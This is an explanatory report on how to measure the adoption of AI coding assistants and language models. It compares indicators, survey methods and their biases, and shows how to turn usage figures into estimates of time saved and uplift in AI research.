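# Measuring the adoption of AI coding assistants and language models

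## What adoption means and which indicator answers which question

AI adoption is the spread of AI tools among the people and organisations that could use them. Researchers express it as an adoption rate, which is the share of a stated population (firms, workers, developers or code repositories) that uses an AI tool in a stated period. Intensity of use is a separate measure of how much adopters use the tool, in days, hours, tasks or share of output.

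Published adoption figures differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys for the Federal Reserve. At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, about 41% of US workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) in their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right because they measure different things. The 78% figure is an employment-weighted rate, which counts every worker at an adopting firm, including any who have never opened an AI tool.

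Software developers matter to AI forecasters out of proportion to their number, because AI companies build their models largely by writing software. A tool that speeds up programming may therefore speed up AI research too.

### The tools, 2021 to 2026

Most of the tools covered here run on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. A chat model is one the user converses with in ordinary language. A coding assistant suggests, explains or edits code while a person directs each step. A coding agent carries out a multi-step programming task, running commands and editing files itself.

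Coding assistants were available before ChatGPT. GitHub (2021), the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. Copilot used the code a developer was working on to suggest the next line or a whole function. OpenAI presented ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new conversational AI system* (2022). OpenAI's launch post (2022) included a sample conversation in which a user pasted in faulty code and asked how to fix it. Developers who worked this way copied the answer into their editor by hand.

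Agents became commercial products in 2025. In February, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced a command-line tool, at first as a limited research preview, that could search a codebase, edit files, write and run tests, and commit the result (save it as a set of changes). On 16 May, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced an agent that works in the cloud on several tasks at once, typically for 1 to 30 minutes each. It can submit its changes as a pull request, a request for colleagues to review them and merge them into the shared code. GitHub made its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, generally available on 25 February 2026. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents were handing hours of work to other agents.

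*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. The software around the model sends it the task and checks the reply for requests to use a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests. The software asks the user's permission if the settings require it, runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model indicates that the task is complete.

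Searching repositories, the stored histories of software projects, can reveal the use of agents but not of line-by-line completion, which leaves no explicit mark there. Agents often leave configuration files, or a line in the commit that names the agent as co-author. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted agents as of 21 February 2026. Product names don't reliably show which kind of tool a developer uses. Copilot began as completion and now also covers chat, an agent mode in the editor and the command-line agent, so a developer who reports using Copilot may be using any of the four.

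### Why forecasters want a baseline

A baseline is a dated estimate of current adoption, with its definition and error range, against which a forecaster judges later change. Forecasters can use a baseline to test forecasts of diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months, so its survey provides both forecasts and the data to check them. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and Allen reports that the actual rate matched that figure by the end of June.

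The next such forecast is harder to score. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms' expectations implied 22% within six months. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a Census figure of 19.8% for the period ending 3 May 2026. That is a little under half of the expected rise, but many firms still had part of the six months left.

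None of these later figures can be used to score a forecast made before November 2025, because the Census Bureau widened its question that month from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. Reported adoption in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, when the question changed. The new wording presumably accounts for most of that increase, since only a few weeks separated the two versions.

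Economists also need a baseline to estimate AI's effect on a whole workforce. An experiment may show that developers finish a coding task in a quarter less time with AI, but the effect across the workforce depends on how many developers use the tool and for how much of their week, which the experiment doesn't measure.

The largest disagreements concern whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Here the quantity of interest is uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's or team's output, or speeds up their work, compared with a stated alternative. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a simple model that turns an estimate of coding uplift into a date. The model has uplift minus one doubling at a steady pace until it reaches the level of an "Automated Coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers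 than give up AI for coding. If uplift today is $U_0$, the level for an Automated Coder is $U^*$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$t = d \times \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put $U_0$ at 2, $U^*$ at 20 and $d$ at five months, which gives a wait of 21 months. Other estimates of present uplift differ. Responses to an internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4, while a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found 1.04 to 1.2. Setting $U_0$ to 4 shortens the wait to 13 months, and setting it to 1.2 lengthens the wait to 33.

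Both estimates have known faults. The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their gains. METR thinks its own figure is too low because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part (a selection effect).

In November 2026 the group made its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was a new estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and the forecasters calculated from this that AI's contribution alone would bring the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate.

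That figure describes research as a whole, and they warn against reading it to mean that staff are 1.7 times as productive. That would be a much smaller change, because research also depends on computing power, which faster staff do not increase. To check such estimates, outsiders have to rely on what the companies release, including system cards, the documents an AI developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and risks.

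### The ladder of indicators

Indicators of adoption range from easily collected measures of how far a tool has spread to more direct measures of the work done with it.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Usual period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or access | People with a paid seat or permission to use the tool | Everyone whose job might call for it | A single date |
| Any use | People who used the tool at least once | The same group, with or without a licence | A month or quarter, or "ever" |
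| Weekly or daily use | People who used it in the past week, or every day of it | The same group | One or two weeks |
| Share of working hours or tasks | Hours worked with AI, or people who use AI for a given task | All hours worked, or everyone who performs that task | One week |
| AI-authored share | Lines, commits or merged changes attributed to AI under a stated rule | All lines, commits or merged changes in the same codebase | A month or quarter |
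| Work delegated to agents | Tasks that an agent carried out from a description | All completed tasks of the same kind | A week or month |

**Licence or access.** Licences predict what a company will spend and give a rough upper limit on use. They can overstate use because, as Benaich points out, a company may pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open. Allen similarly treats the employment-weighted 78% as a good upper bound on the scope of access to AI tools at work. But measures based on company decisions miss some use. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in 23% of firms, when only 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function, and some of those workers were at firms that had not adopted it at all.

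Choosing a good denominator for an adoption rate takes work. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the spread of Copilot CLI at Microsoft, where they work. They started with everyone who had a software engineer's job title. They then removed two large divisions with broad access to the rival Claude Code, people elsewhere in the company who held Claude Code licences, and people who had lost such a licence, so that everyone left faced the same choice. Researchers who rely on public repositories have no such list, and they cannot distinguish a developer who uses an agent with its traces switched off from one who uses no agent.

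**Any use** indicates reach, or how many people have encountered the tool and could form an opinion of it. The rate depends on the length of the period, since everyone who used a tool in the past week also used it in the past month. The indicator's main defect is that it counts a single trial as adoption, and what leads people to try a tool may not lead them to keep using it.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues distinguished trying a tool from staying with it by counting engineers as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least 5 of the 14 days that began with first use. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than engineers who had never used it there. Yet earlier users of editor Copilot, at every level of use, had 12% to 15% lower odds of staying. Murphy-Hill and colleagues interpret this as a sign that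 these engineers had a familiar alternative to fall back on. Colleagues' use was associated with higher odds of both trying and staying, but much more strongly with trying. Where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager were using Copilot CLI, the odds of trying it were 216% higher and the odds of staying were 66% higher. A forecast extrapolated from first uses therefore reflects word of mouth more than habit.

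**Weekly or daily use.** Frequent use is a better predictor of changes in output. Microsoft's engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a command-line agent on three days than in their own weeks without it, and 50% more in weeks when they used it on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call this an association, because engineers may use the tool more in weeks when their work is easier.

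Adoption figures vary widely with the frequency of use they measure. In November 2025, in the worker survey that Allen used, 40.7% of the US workforce used generative AI at work at all, 35.2% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it daily. Even a daily user may use the tool very little. When the Microsoft researchers counted days of Copilot use in the editor, one accepted suggestion or one chat message made a day count as active. A developer who accepts a single line each morning and one who has had the assistant write every function for months can both be daily users.

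**Share of working hours or tasks.** This indicator measures how much of people's work involves AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (February 2025) combined workers' answers about how intensively they used AI with the days and hours they had worked, which gives only lower and upper bounds. The 21.8% of workers who had used AI in the past week used it in between 6.0% and 24.9% of their working hours, or between 1.3% and 5.4% of all workers' hours. This indicator predicts economic effects better than any count of users, but it includes every hour in which a person used AI, even if the AI contributed little.

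Measuring adoption by task shows where in the economy AI is used. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of people performing each task who use AI for it. That share was at least one in five for 40% of job tasks, but at least half for less than 3% of them, according to a St. Louis Fed column on the same research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Many forecasts instead use "exposure" scores, which rate how much AI could help with a job. These scores explain only about half of the variation in actual use across workers, so they are a weak substitute for asking people how they use AI.

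**AI-authored share** is the fraction of code that an AI tool wrote. It predicts how much machine-written code people will have to review and maintain, and how badly losing the tool would hurt. The measured share depends on the attribution rule. If a developer accepts a suggested line and then rewrites half of it, one rule assigns the line to the AI and another to the developer.

Even under a fixed counting rule, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of time saved. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code a typical engineer merged per day rose to eight times its 2024 level. The remaining share, less than a fifth, could therefore amount to up to about 1.6 times the 2024 total, so these figures are compatible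 with engineers still writing as much code by hand as they did in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

**Work delegated to agents.** In its Codex announcement, OpenAI distinguished pairing, in which a developer and a tool work together in real time, from delegation, in which the developer hands over a task and reviews the result later. Delegation is the indicator to watch for signs that output depends less on how many hours people work, since one person can run several agents at once. It is also the least standardised indicator, because renaming a variable and rebuilding a module each count as one task.

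Converting tasks into the human hours they replaced introduces a different error, because it can count work that people would not otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. No one would have been assigned to it for that long, so the fixes, though valuable, did not free four years of anyone's time.

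Logs of machine activity are exact, but they don't directly measure human use. Agents send much of their work as API traffic, meaning requests that companies' own software sends to a model, rather than as chat conversations. One instruction from a developer can set off a long series of these requests, so counting them overstates human use, while counting chat users misses them. Counts of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill, have a similar problem. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report that Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the heaviest user alone could have cost the company over $1.4 million. A finance department needs these figures, but they are not evidence of how much work anyone finished.

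### From use to time saved

A headcount of users becomes an estimate of time saved only after three further steps:

*aggregate time saved = share of people using × share of their time in the relevant work × share of that work done with AI × saving on that work*

The formula holds because each factor takes as its denominator the quantity that the factor before it singled out, so that everything in between cancels:

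$$\frac{\text{hours saved}}{\text{all hours}} = \frac{\text{users' hours}}{\text{all hours}} \times \frac{\text{relevant hours}}{\text{users' hours}} \times \frac{\text{AI hours}}{\text{relevant hours}} \times \frac{\text{hours saved}}{\text{AI hours}}$$

"Relevant hours" are the hours users spend on the kind of work in question, and "AI hours" are the part of those hours spent on tasks they do with AI. All hours are counted as they would have been without the tool. The first fraction equals the share of people who use AI if users work about as many hours as everyone else.

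Take a hypothetical company with 1,000 developers. Of these, 950 have a licence, 900 used the tool this month and 600 use it daily. Coding takes up 35% of their time, the daily users apply AI to 40% of their coding, and it saves 25% of the time on that part. Counting daily users only, the saving is

$$0.60 \times 0.35 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.021$$

or 2.1% of all hours. With a 40-hour week the company has 40,000 hours to account for. Daily users work 24,000 of them and spend 8,400 of those on coding, 3,360 with AI, and they save 840. That is the working time of 21 developers, or 84 minutes a week for each daily user.

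Multiplying the 90% monthly rate by the 25% saving found in an experiment gives a total saving of 22.5%, the equivalent of 225 developers, which is nearly eleven times too high. Using monthly instead of daily users accounts for a factor of only 1.5. The remaining factor of seven comes from leaving out the two middle terms, which amounts to assuming that developers spend all their time coding and always use AI for it. If the 300 people who used the tool this month but not daily apply AI to a tenth of their coding with the same saving, the total rises only from 2.1% to about 2.4%.

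Of the four factors, the share of time in the relevant work can change the result a great deal, depending on what counts as coding. *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, put coding at about 11% of the working week and listed debugging separately at 9%. A survey by the software company JetBrains, cited in *Knowledge Activation* (2026), put coding at more than 60% because it included debugging, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and similar activities. In the example, the saving is 0.7% of all hours with a share of 11%, and 3.6% with a share of 60%. Either definition works if the other two factors use the same one. A saving measured on writing new functions, for example, should not be multiplied by a share of time that includes debugging.

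National data can be used to check the method. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives three figures for US workers in the second quarter of 2026: 39.2% had used generative AI for work in the past week, AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours, and workers saved 2.2% of all work hours. Dividing each figure by the one before shows that weekly users worked with AI for about 16% of their hours and saved about 21 minutes for each hour they worked with it. So 60 minutes with AI replaced 81 without it, a saving of 26% on that work. The three figures are consistent with each other. The 2.2% total is close to the invented company's 2.1% only by coincidence.

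The 2.2% is based on workers' own estimates. In the survey that Bick, Blandin and Deming describe in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, people who used AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They choose from brackets ranging from less than one hour to more than four, and everyone else counts as having saved no time. A person who saved fifteen hours is therefore in the same top bracket as one who saved five, and workers may misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI. The answers also don't show what workers did with the time they saved.

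The decomposition also limits how much faster coding can raise output, which helps in judging large claims. If AI instantly did all the coding for the hypothetical company's 1,000 developers, it would save 35% of their hours, and they could then do at most 1/0.65, or 1.54, times as much work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that their output was about four times as high with its newest model as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. To quadruple output, AI must remove three quarters of the hours the work would otherwise take, which faster coding alone cannot do for people who divide their week as the surveyed developers do. Either AI helps these researchers with far more than coding, or coding fills far more of their week, or the estimate is too high. Anthropic expects the true figure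 was somewhat lower.

### Matching the indicator to the forecast

A forecast question should name the population, the period and the wording of the measure that will settle it. The last column of the table gives the figure that people most often substitute for the indicator, or the one that would mislead a forecaster most.

| Forecasting question | Indicator to use | Figure that misleads |
|---|---|---|
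| How fast is AI spreading among businesses? | Share of firms using AI, each firm counted once, under unchanged question wording | Employment-weighted rate, which large firms dominate |
| How many people use AI in their work? | Weekly use among all workers | Licences, or the number of people at adopting firms |
| What will companies spend on AI tools? | Licences, payments and tokens billed | Share of staff who have ever used the tool |
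| Will developers keep using a new agent? | Share of first-time users still active after a set number of days | Running total of first uses |
| Which occupations will AI change first? | Share of people performing each task who use AI for it | Exposure scores |
| How much working time does AI save across a workforce? | All four factors of the decomposition, or hours saved measured directly | Monthly use multiplied by the saving in an experiment |
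| How much machine-written code will people have to review and maintain? | AI-authored share together with the total volume of code | AI-authored share alone |
| Is output growing faster than the hours people work? | Completed work delegated to agents, with the unit of work stated | Tokens or API requests |
| Is AI speeding up AI research? | Uplift against a stated alternative, and the pace of progress as a whole | Lines of code per engineer |

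## Measuring workplace use with business surveys, worker surveys and payment records

Between November 2025 and autumn 2026, estimates of the share of businesses using AI ranged from 18% in the US Census Bureau's survey, which runs every two weeks, to nearly 90% in a 2026 survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, reports that the McKinsey figure is the share of respondents who said their organisations used AI regularly.

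Other estimates fall in between. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries. In the UK, researchers interviewed businesses by telephone for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), and the ONS, the national statistics office, runs a separate business survey. Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards and expense software, counts its customers' payments to AI companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) outlines this method. The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the worker figures in the previous section, surveys individual workers instead of firms.

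| Source | Who answers | What counts as use | Period | The figure is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, AI supplement | Whoever replies for a US firm | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Firms; or workers, by employer | 18%; or 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | Nov 2025 | Workers | 41% |
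| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | At least one AI technology | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Firms, averaged over four countries | 69% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | UK businesses, by telephone | At least one AI technology | Jan to Apr 2026 | UK businesses | 32% |
| ONS | UK businesses | At least one AI technology | June 2026 | Businesses with 10 or more staff | 35% |
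| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Respondents, weighted by their country's share of world GDP | Nearly 90% |
| Ramp | No one (payment records) | Any payment for an AI product that month | Sept 2026 | US businesses that use Ramp | 55.9% |

Weighting explains less of this spread than one might expect. Who answers, and which firms agree to take part, seem to matter more.

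### The Census Bureau's survey of firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million US businesses with employees, excluding farms. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the Bureau divides them into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts each panel every 12 weeks for a year. It selects businesses by employer tax number, so a company with several numbers can count as several businesses. Participation is voluntary, according to the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, and only about one in ten recipients responds.

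That still produces around 20,000 responses every two weeks, enough to keep chance error in the national rate small. But a large sample doesn't prevent bias if firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to fill in the form.

A different panel answers each survey, so the rate can fall even when no firm has cut back its use of AI. Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to healthcare organisations, tabulates the results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The national rate fell from 18.9% in the two weeks to 25 January 2026 to 17.5% in the two weeks to 8 February. But the February respondents presumably belonged to the panel that had last answered 12 weeks earlier, when the rate was 17.3%, so that panel seems to contain fewer adopters. An average of six consecutive surveys covers every panel once, and on that measure adoption rose from just under 18% in the 12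 weeks to 25 January to 23.3% in the 12 weeks to 4 October.

Sources can also date the same survey result differently. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) dates the 19.8% rate mentioned earlier by its collection period, which ended on 3 May 2026. Kent Applied dates it 19 April, the last day of the two weeks the question covered. Anyone who combines figures from the two pages without noticing this will count one survey twice or skip one.

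The November 2025 change of wording is the larger problem. Until then, the Bureau had asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, because it wanted to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the rate of AI use as 3.7% in September 2023, when the question was new, and about 10% by late 2025. The broader question raised it to about 18%.

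Multiplying an industry's rate in the old series by the ratio of the new national rate to the old one would overstate AI use in some industries and understate it in others. Based on the increases Allen reports, the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from under 5% to about 12% in manufacturing. A consultancy that wrote its reports with AI could already answer yes to the old question, but a manufacturer that used AI only for marketing could not.

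The Bureau changed the question again for the survey it began collecting on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order from President Trump, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the former name was AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces all three versions of the question, which show that the examples changed along with the name. The old list had technical terms such as machine learning and natural language processing, while the new one mentions generative tools for marketing, product design or coding. More familiar examples could raise the reported rate and an unfamiliar name could lower it, so a steady rate would not show that the changes did not affect answers.

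The result has been steady so far. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% for the last survey with the old name, and 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two with the new one. But more firms now answer "do not know". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts their share at 13.9%, up from the 10% to 11% that Allen reports for late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

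"Do not know" answers lower the headline rate because the Bureau leaves them in the denominator. At the end of 2025, about 18% of firms answered yes. The rate was about 20% among firms that gave a definite answer, and it would have been close to 29% if every firm that did not know was using AI. A growing number of unsure firms can hold down the published rate while actual use rises.

### Counting firms or counting workers

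The Bureau's headline rate counts a bakery with four employees and a bank with 100,000 as one firm each, while the employment-weighted rate counts their workers. Suppose an economy has 900 firms with 5 workers each, of which 15% adopt AI, and 100 firms with 100 workers each, of which 40% adopt it. The adopters are 135 small firms with 675 workers and 40 large firms with 4,000 workers. As a share of firms and as a share of employment, adoption is

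$$\frac{135 + 40}{1{,}000} = 17.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{675 + 4{,}000}{4{,}500 + 10{,}000} = 32.2\%$$

The second rate is nearly twice the first because the large firms, a tenth of all firms, employ 69% of the workers. If 40% of the staff at adopting firms use AI, only 12.9% of all workers use it.

These invented numbers are close to the real ones. The Bureau added a supplement of extra questions on AI to the surveys it collected between November 2025 and February 2026. Bonney and colleagues found that weighting those responses by employment raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues used a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms and found that under 6% used any of five AI-related technologies, but just over 18% when weighted by employment. Weighting at least tripled the rate in 2018, when fewer small firms had adopted AI, but less than doubled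 the recent one. The two surveys are not directly comparable, since the older one covered technologies such as automated guided vehicles and predates chat models.

Larger firms are still much more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of the six surveys to 4 October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. In the smaller size classes, the rate was between 21% and 24%. Firms with one to four employees were at 23.3%, slightly above those with five to nine. Because the smallest firms make up about 57% of all US firms, they largely determine the national rate.

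The October rates can also give a rough update of the 32%. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. Weighting Willison's rates by each size class's share of employment gives about 34%. This is probably too low, because the top class includes both firms with 300 workers and firms with 100,000, and the very largest adopt more.

The Census Bureau's adoption rates for the survey ending 3 May 2026 range from 39.7% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, to around 14% in retail, with finance and insurance at 33.9%. A poster by Bonney and colleagues gives much higher rates for the same period or earlier, at 51% in information and 52% in finance. The poster does not state how these figures are weighted, but they are almost certainly weighted by employment. Comparing them with the Bureau's May figures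 would wrongly suggest that adoption fell steeply.

The supplement also covers the business functions in which firms use AI. Among adopting firms, 57% used AI in three or fewer of 15 functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). As a share of all firms, about 9% used AI in sales and marketing and about 7% in IT. Distribution, production and sourcing were the least common, which fits the large jump in reported AI use in manufacturing when the Bureau stopped asking only about production.

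Separate questions covered what workers did with generative AI. Writing or editing was the most common use (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). 65% of firms used it for three tasks or fewer. A firm can count as an adopter whether one person edits emails with a chatbot or the firm has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

### Asking workers

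Surveys of workers don't rely on respondents knowing what their colleagues do. The Real-Time Population Survey has collected about 5,000 responses each quarter since August 2024 from US adults aged 18 to 64. Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues recruit participants through a commercial online panel and pay them for each completed survey. They set targets for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics, then weight the answers to match the government's main household survey of employment.

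People who sign up for paid online surveys may be more willing than most to try a chatbot, and weighting by age or education would not remove that difference. Bick and colleagues have some evidence against a large bias. Their results match government surveys on hours, earnings, job tenure and working from home, none of which they used to select participants. Their estimate of ChatGPT use is also close to one from a survey that sampled home addresses at random and included people without internet access.

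The main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. It sets no time limit, whereas the Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks. This makes little difference in practice, because most of those who said yes in November 2025 had used generative AI within the past week. The overall rate had reached 43% by early 2026, according to a St. Louis Fed analysis that the ONS cites.

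Daily users made up 29% of all users in November 2025, and Allen cites another national survey that found a similar share, 33%, in December. But AI assisted in only 6.3% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

Bick and colleagues also ask about tasks. They show respondents the ten most important tasks for their occupation, according to a government database, and ask which they perform and which they do with generative AI. Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations but exceeded 70% in only one out of six, and it did not exceed 70% for any single task. People in the same job, doing much the same work, differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

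The Census survey misses some AI use, as a comparison with the worker survey shows. In the winter of 2025–26, about 41% of workers used AI, but only 32% worked at firms counted as adopters. If every firm's respondent knew about all staff use and counted it, each worker who used AI would make their employer an adopter, so the share of workers at adopting firms would be at least as high as the share who use AI.

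Differences in coverage can hardly explain this gap. The worker survey includes government employees and the self-employed, whom the Bureau's survey of employers leaves out. If those groups made up a quarter of workers, closing the gap would require every employee of an adopting firm and more than two thirds of the omitted workers to use AI.

The Bureau's own supplement supports this conclusion. Firms in which workers used AI for their tasks accounted for 41% of employment, nine percentage points more than firms that reported using AI in a business function. Some respondents evidently knew that staff used AI but did not count it as use by the business. Allen suggests that years of questions about production may have led respondents to think only of substantial use. Other respondents will not have known that their staff used AI. The gap between worker and firm reports is large in wholesale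 trade, where 48% of workers but only 13% of firms reported using AI in late 2025, although part of that gap arises because workers are concentrated in large firms.

### Asking executives

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of how their own firms use AI. They asked firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, with help from central banks, which executives are more likely to answer. Most respondents were chief executives, chief financial officers or senior finance managers. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI.

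More than two thirds of the executives in the survey used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours. This figure is easy to misread as their staff's use. It is lower than the average US worker's two and a half hours, though the worker figure is from a few months later. An executive who asks a chatbot to summarise a report once a week may have little idea how heavily the firm's programmers rely on AI.

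The 78% in the previous section comes from the US part of the survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta carried out with 1,032 responses. The ONS describes it as the share of US firms, but the rate is weighted by employment. Counting each responding firm once gives 69.4%, which matches the four-country average only by chance.

Allen thinks the differences between this survey and the Census Bureau's come mainly from the kinds of firm in each sample and from counting workers instead of firms. The samples do differ, with firms of 250 or more employees supplying 27.4% of the Atlanta responses but only 2.2% of the Bureau's. But the supplement, which appeared a month after Allen's analysis, counts against this explanation. Weighting by employment raises the Bureau's rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, so the other 46 points must have another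 cause.

The wording of the question is one possible explanation for the gap between the two surveys. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, text generation with large language models, and "other". A list reminds respondents of uses they might otherwise forget, and this one includes machines that some firms would not think of as AI. But the employment-weighted share using large language models alone was 54%, still well above the Bureau's 32% for AI of any kind.

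UK data can help test this, because the ONS classifies AI into nearly the same technologies. In June 2026 it found that 35% of businesses with 10 or more employees used at least one of them, as did 49% of those with 250 or more. About six months earlier, executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had put UK adoption at 71%. So listing technologies does not by itself produce a high figure, and neither does focusing on large firms, unless the very largest are far more likely to use AI than other firms with 250 or more employees.

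The remaining possible explanations for the gap are differences in who answers and which firms take part. An executive may know of projects that the person who fills in an official form does not. Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to present their firms as modern. Those who agree to join a central bank's panel may also run more active firms than those who decline. The published results are not enough to separate these explanations, so it is better to treat the executives' figure as a high estimate than as a correction to the official figures.

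Executives can also miss use that staff conceal or never mention. Early workplace surveys found employees using generative AI without the approval or knowledge of managers. Missing some use would lower executives' estimates, so it cannot explain why those estimates exceed everyone else's. It matters more for questions about how much staff use AI. The ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI and what share of their employees did. An ONS survey of individuals in May and June 2026 found that 55% of working people in Great Britain used AI, although that figure includes use for education.

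Results also vary widely among other UK surveys. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade completed 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026 and found that 32% of businesses used AI. A year earlier, Technopolis, a research company working for the government, found 16% in a survey of similar size. The 32% is close to the ONS figure of 28% for businesses with fewer than 10 staff, which make up most UK businesses. But IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reported a March figure of 54% from the British Chambers of Commerce, a business association, even though about 94% of its respondents were small and medium-sized firms.

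The surveys agree more on the direction of change than on the level of use. The government's figure doubled in about a year, and the Chambers' rose from 35% to 54%. A survey with an unrepresentative sample can still be useful for tracking change if its organisers keep the sample and the question the same.

### McKinsey's survey and Ramp's payments

McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and profiting from it, so it has a commercial interest in showing that adoption is widespread and that companies struggle to profit. Its survey is also a poor guide to the typical business. The respondents are individuals describing their organisations, and 36% of them work at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion. The weights adjust for the size of each respondent's national economy, but they don't make the sample representative of companies within a country.

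The phrase "at least one business function" pushes the result higher still. Suppose each team in a company has a 5% chance of using AI regularly, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ teams does is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

which is 14% for a company with 3 teams and 92% for a company with 50. The same low rate of use within teams looks like rare adoption among small companies and near-universal adoption among large ones. Once most large companies have passed this low bar, the measure can hardly rise any further, however much their use grows. Nearly nine in ten is therefore a reasonable answer to whether large organisations have begun using AI somewhere, and no answer at all to how many businesses have adopted it.

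Ramp's index uses transactions, so it avoids errors that arise from what survey respondents remember and how they present themselves. It counts a business as an adopter in any month the business pays for an AI product or service. By that rule, 55.9% of the businesses in the index had adopted AI in September 2026, more than twice the Census Bureau's rate at the time. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but all of them use Ramp, so the St. Louis Fed's summary that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI is true only of that group. Companies that choose a new financial technology provider are probably quicker to buy other new technology too. Ramp also has an incentive to publicise the growth of AI bills, because it sells software for managing them.

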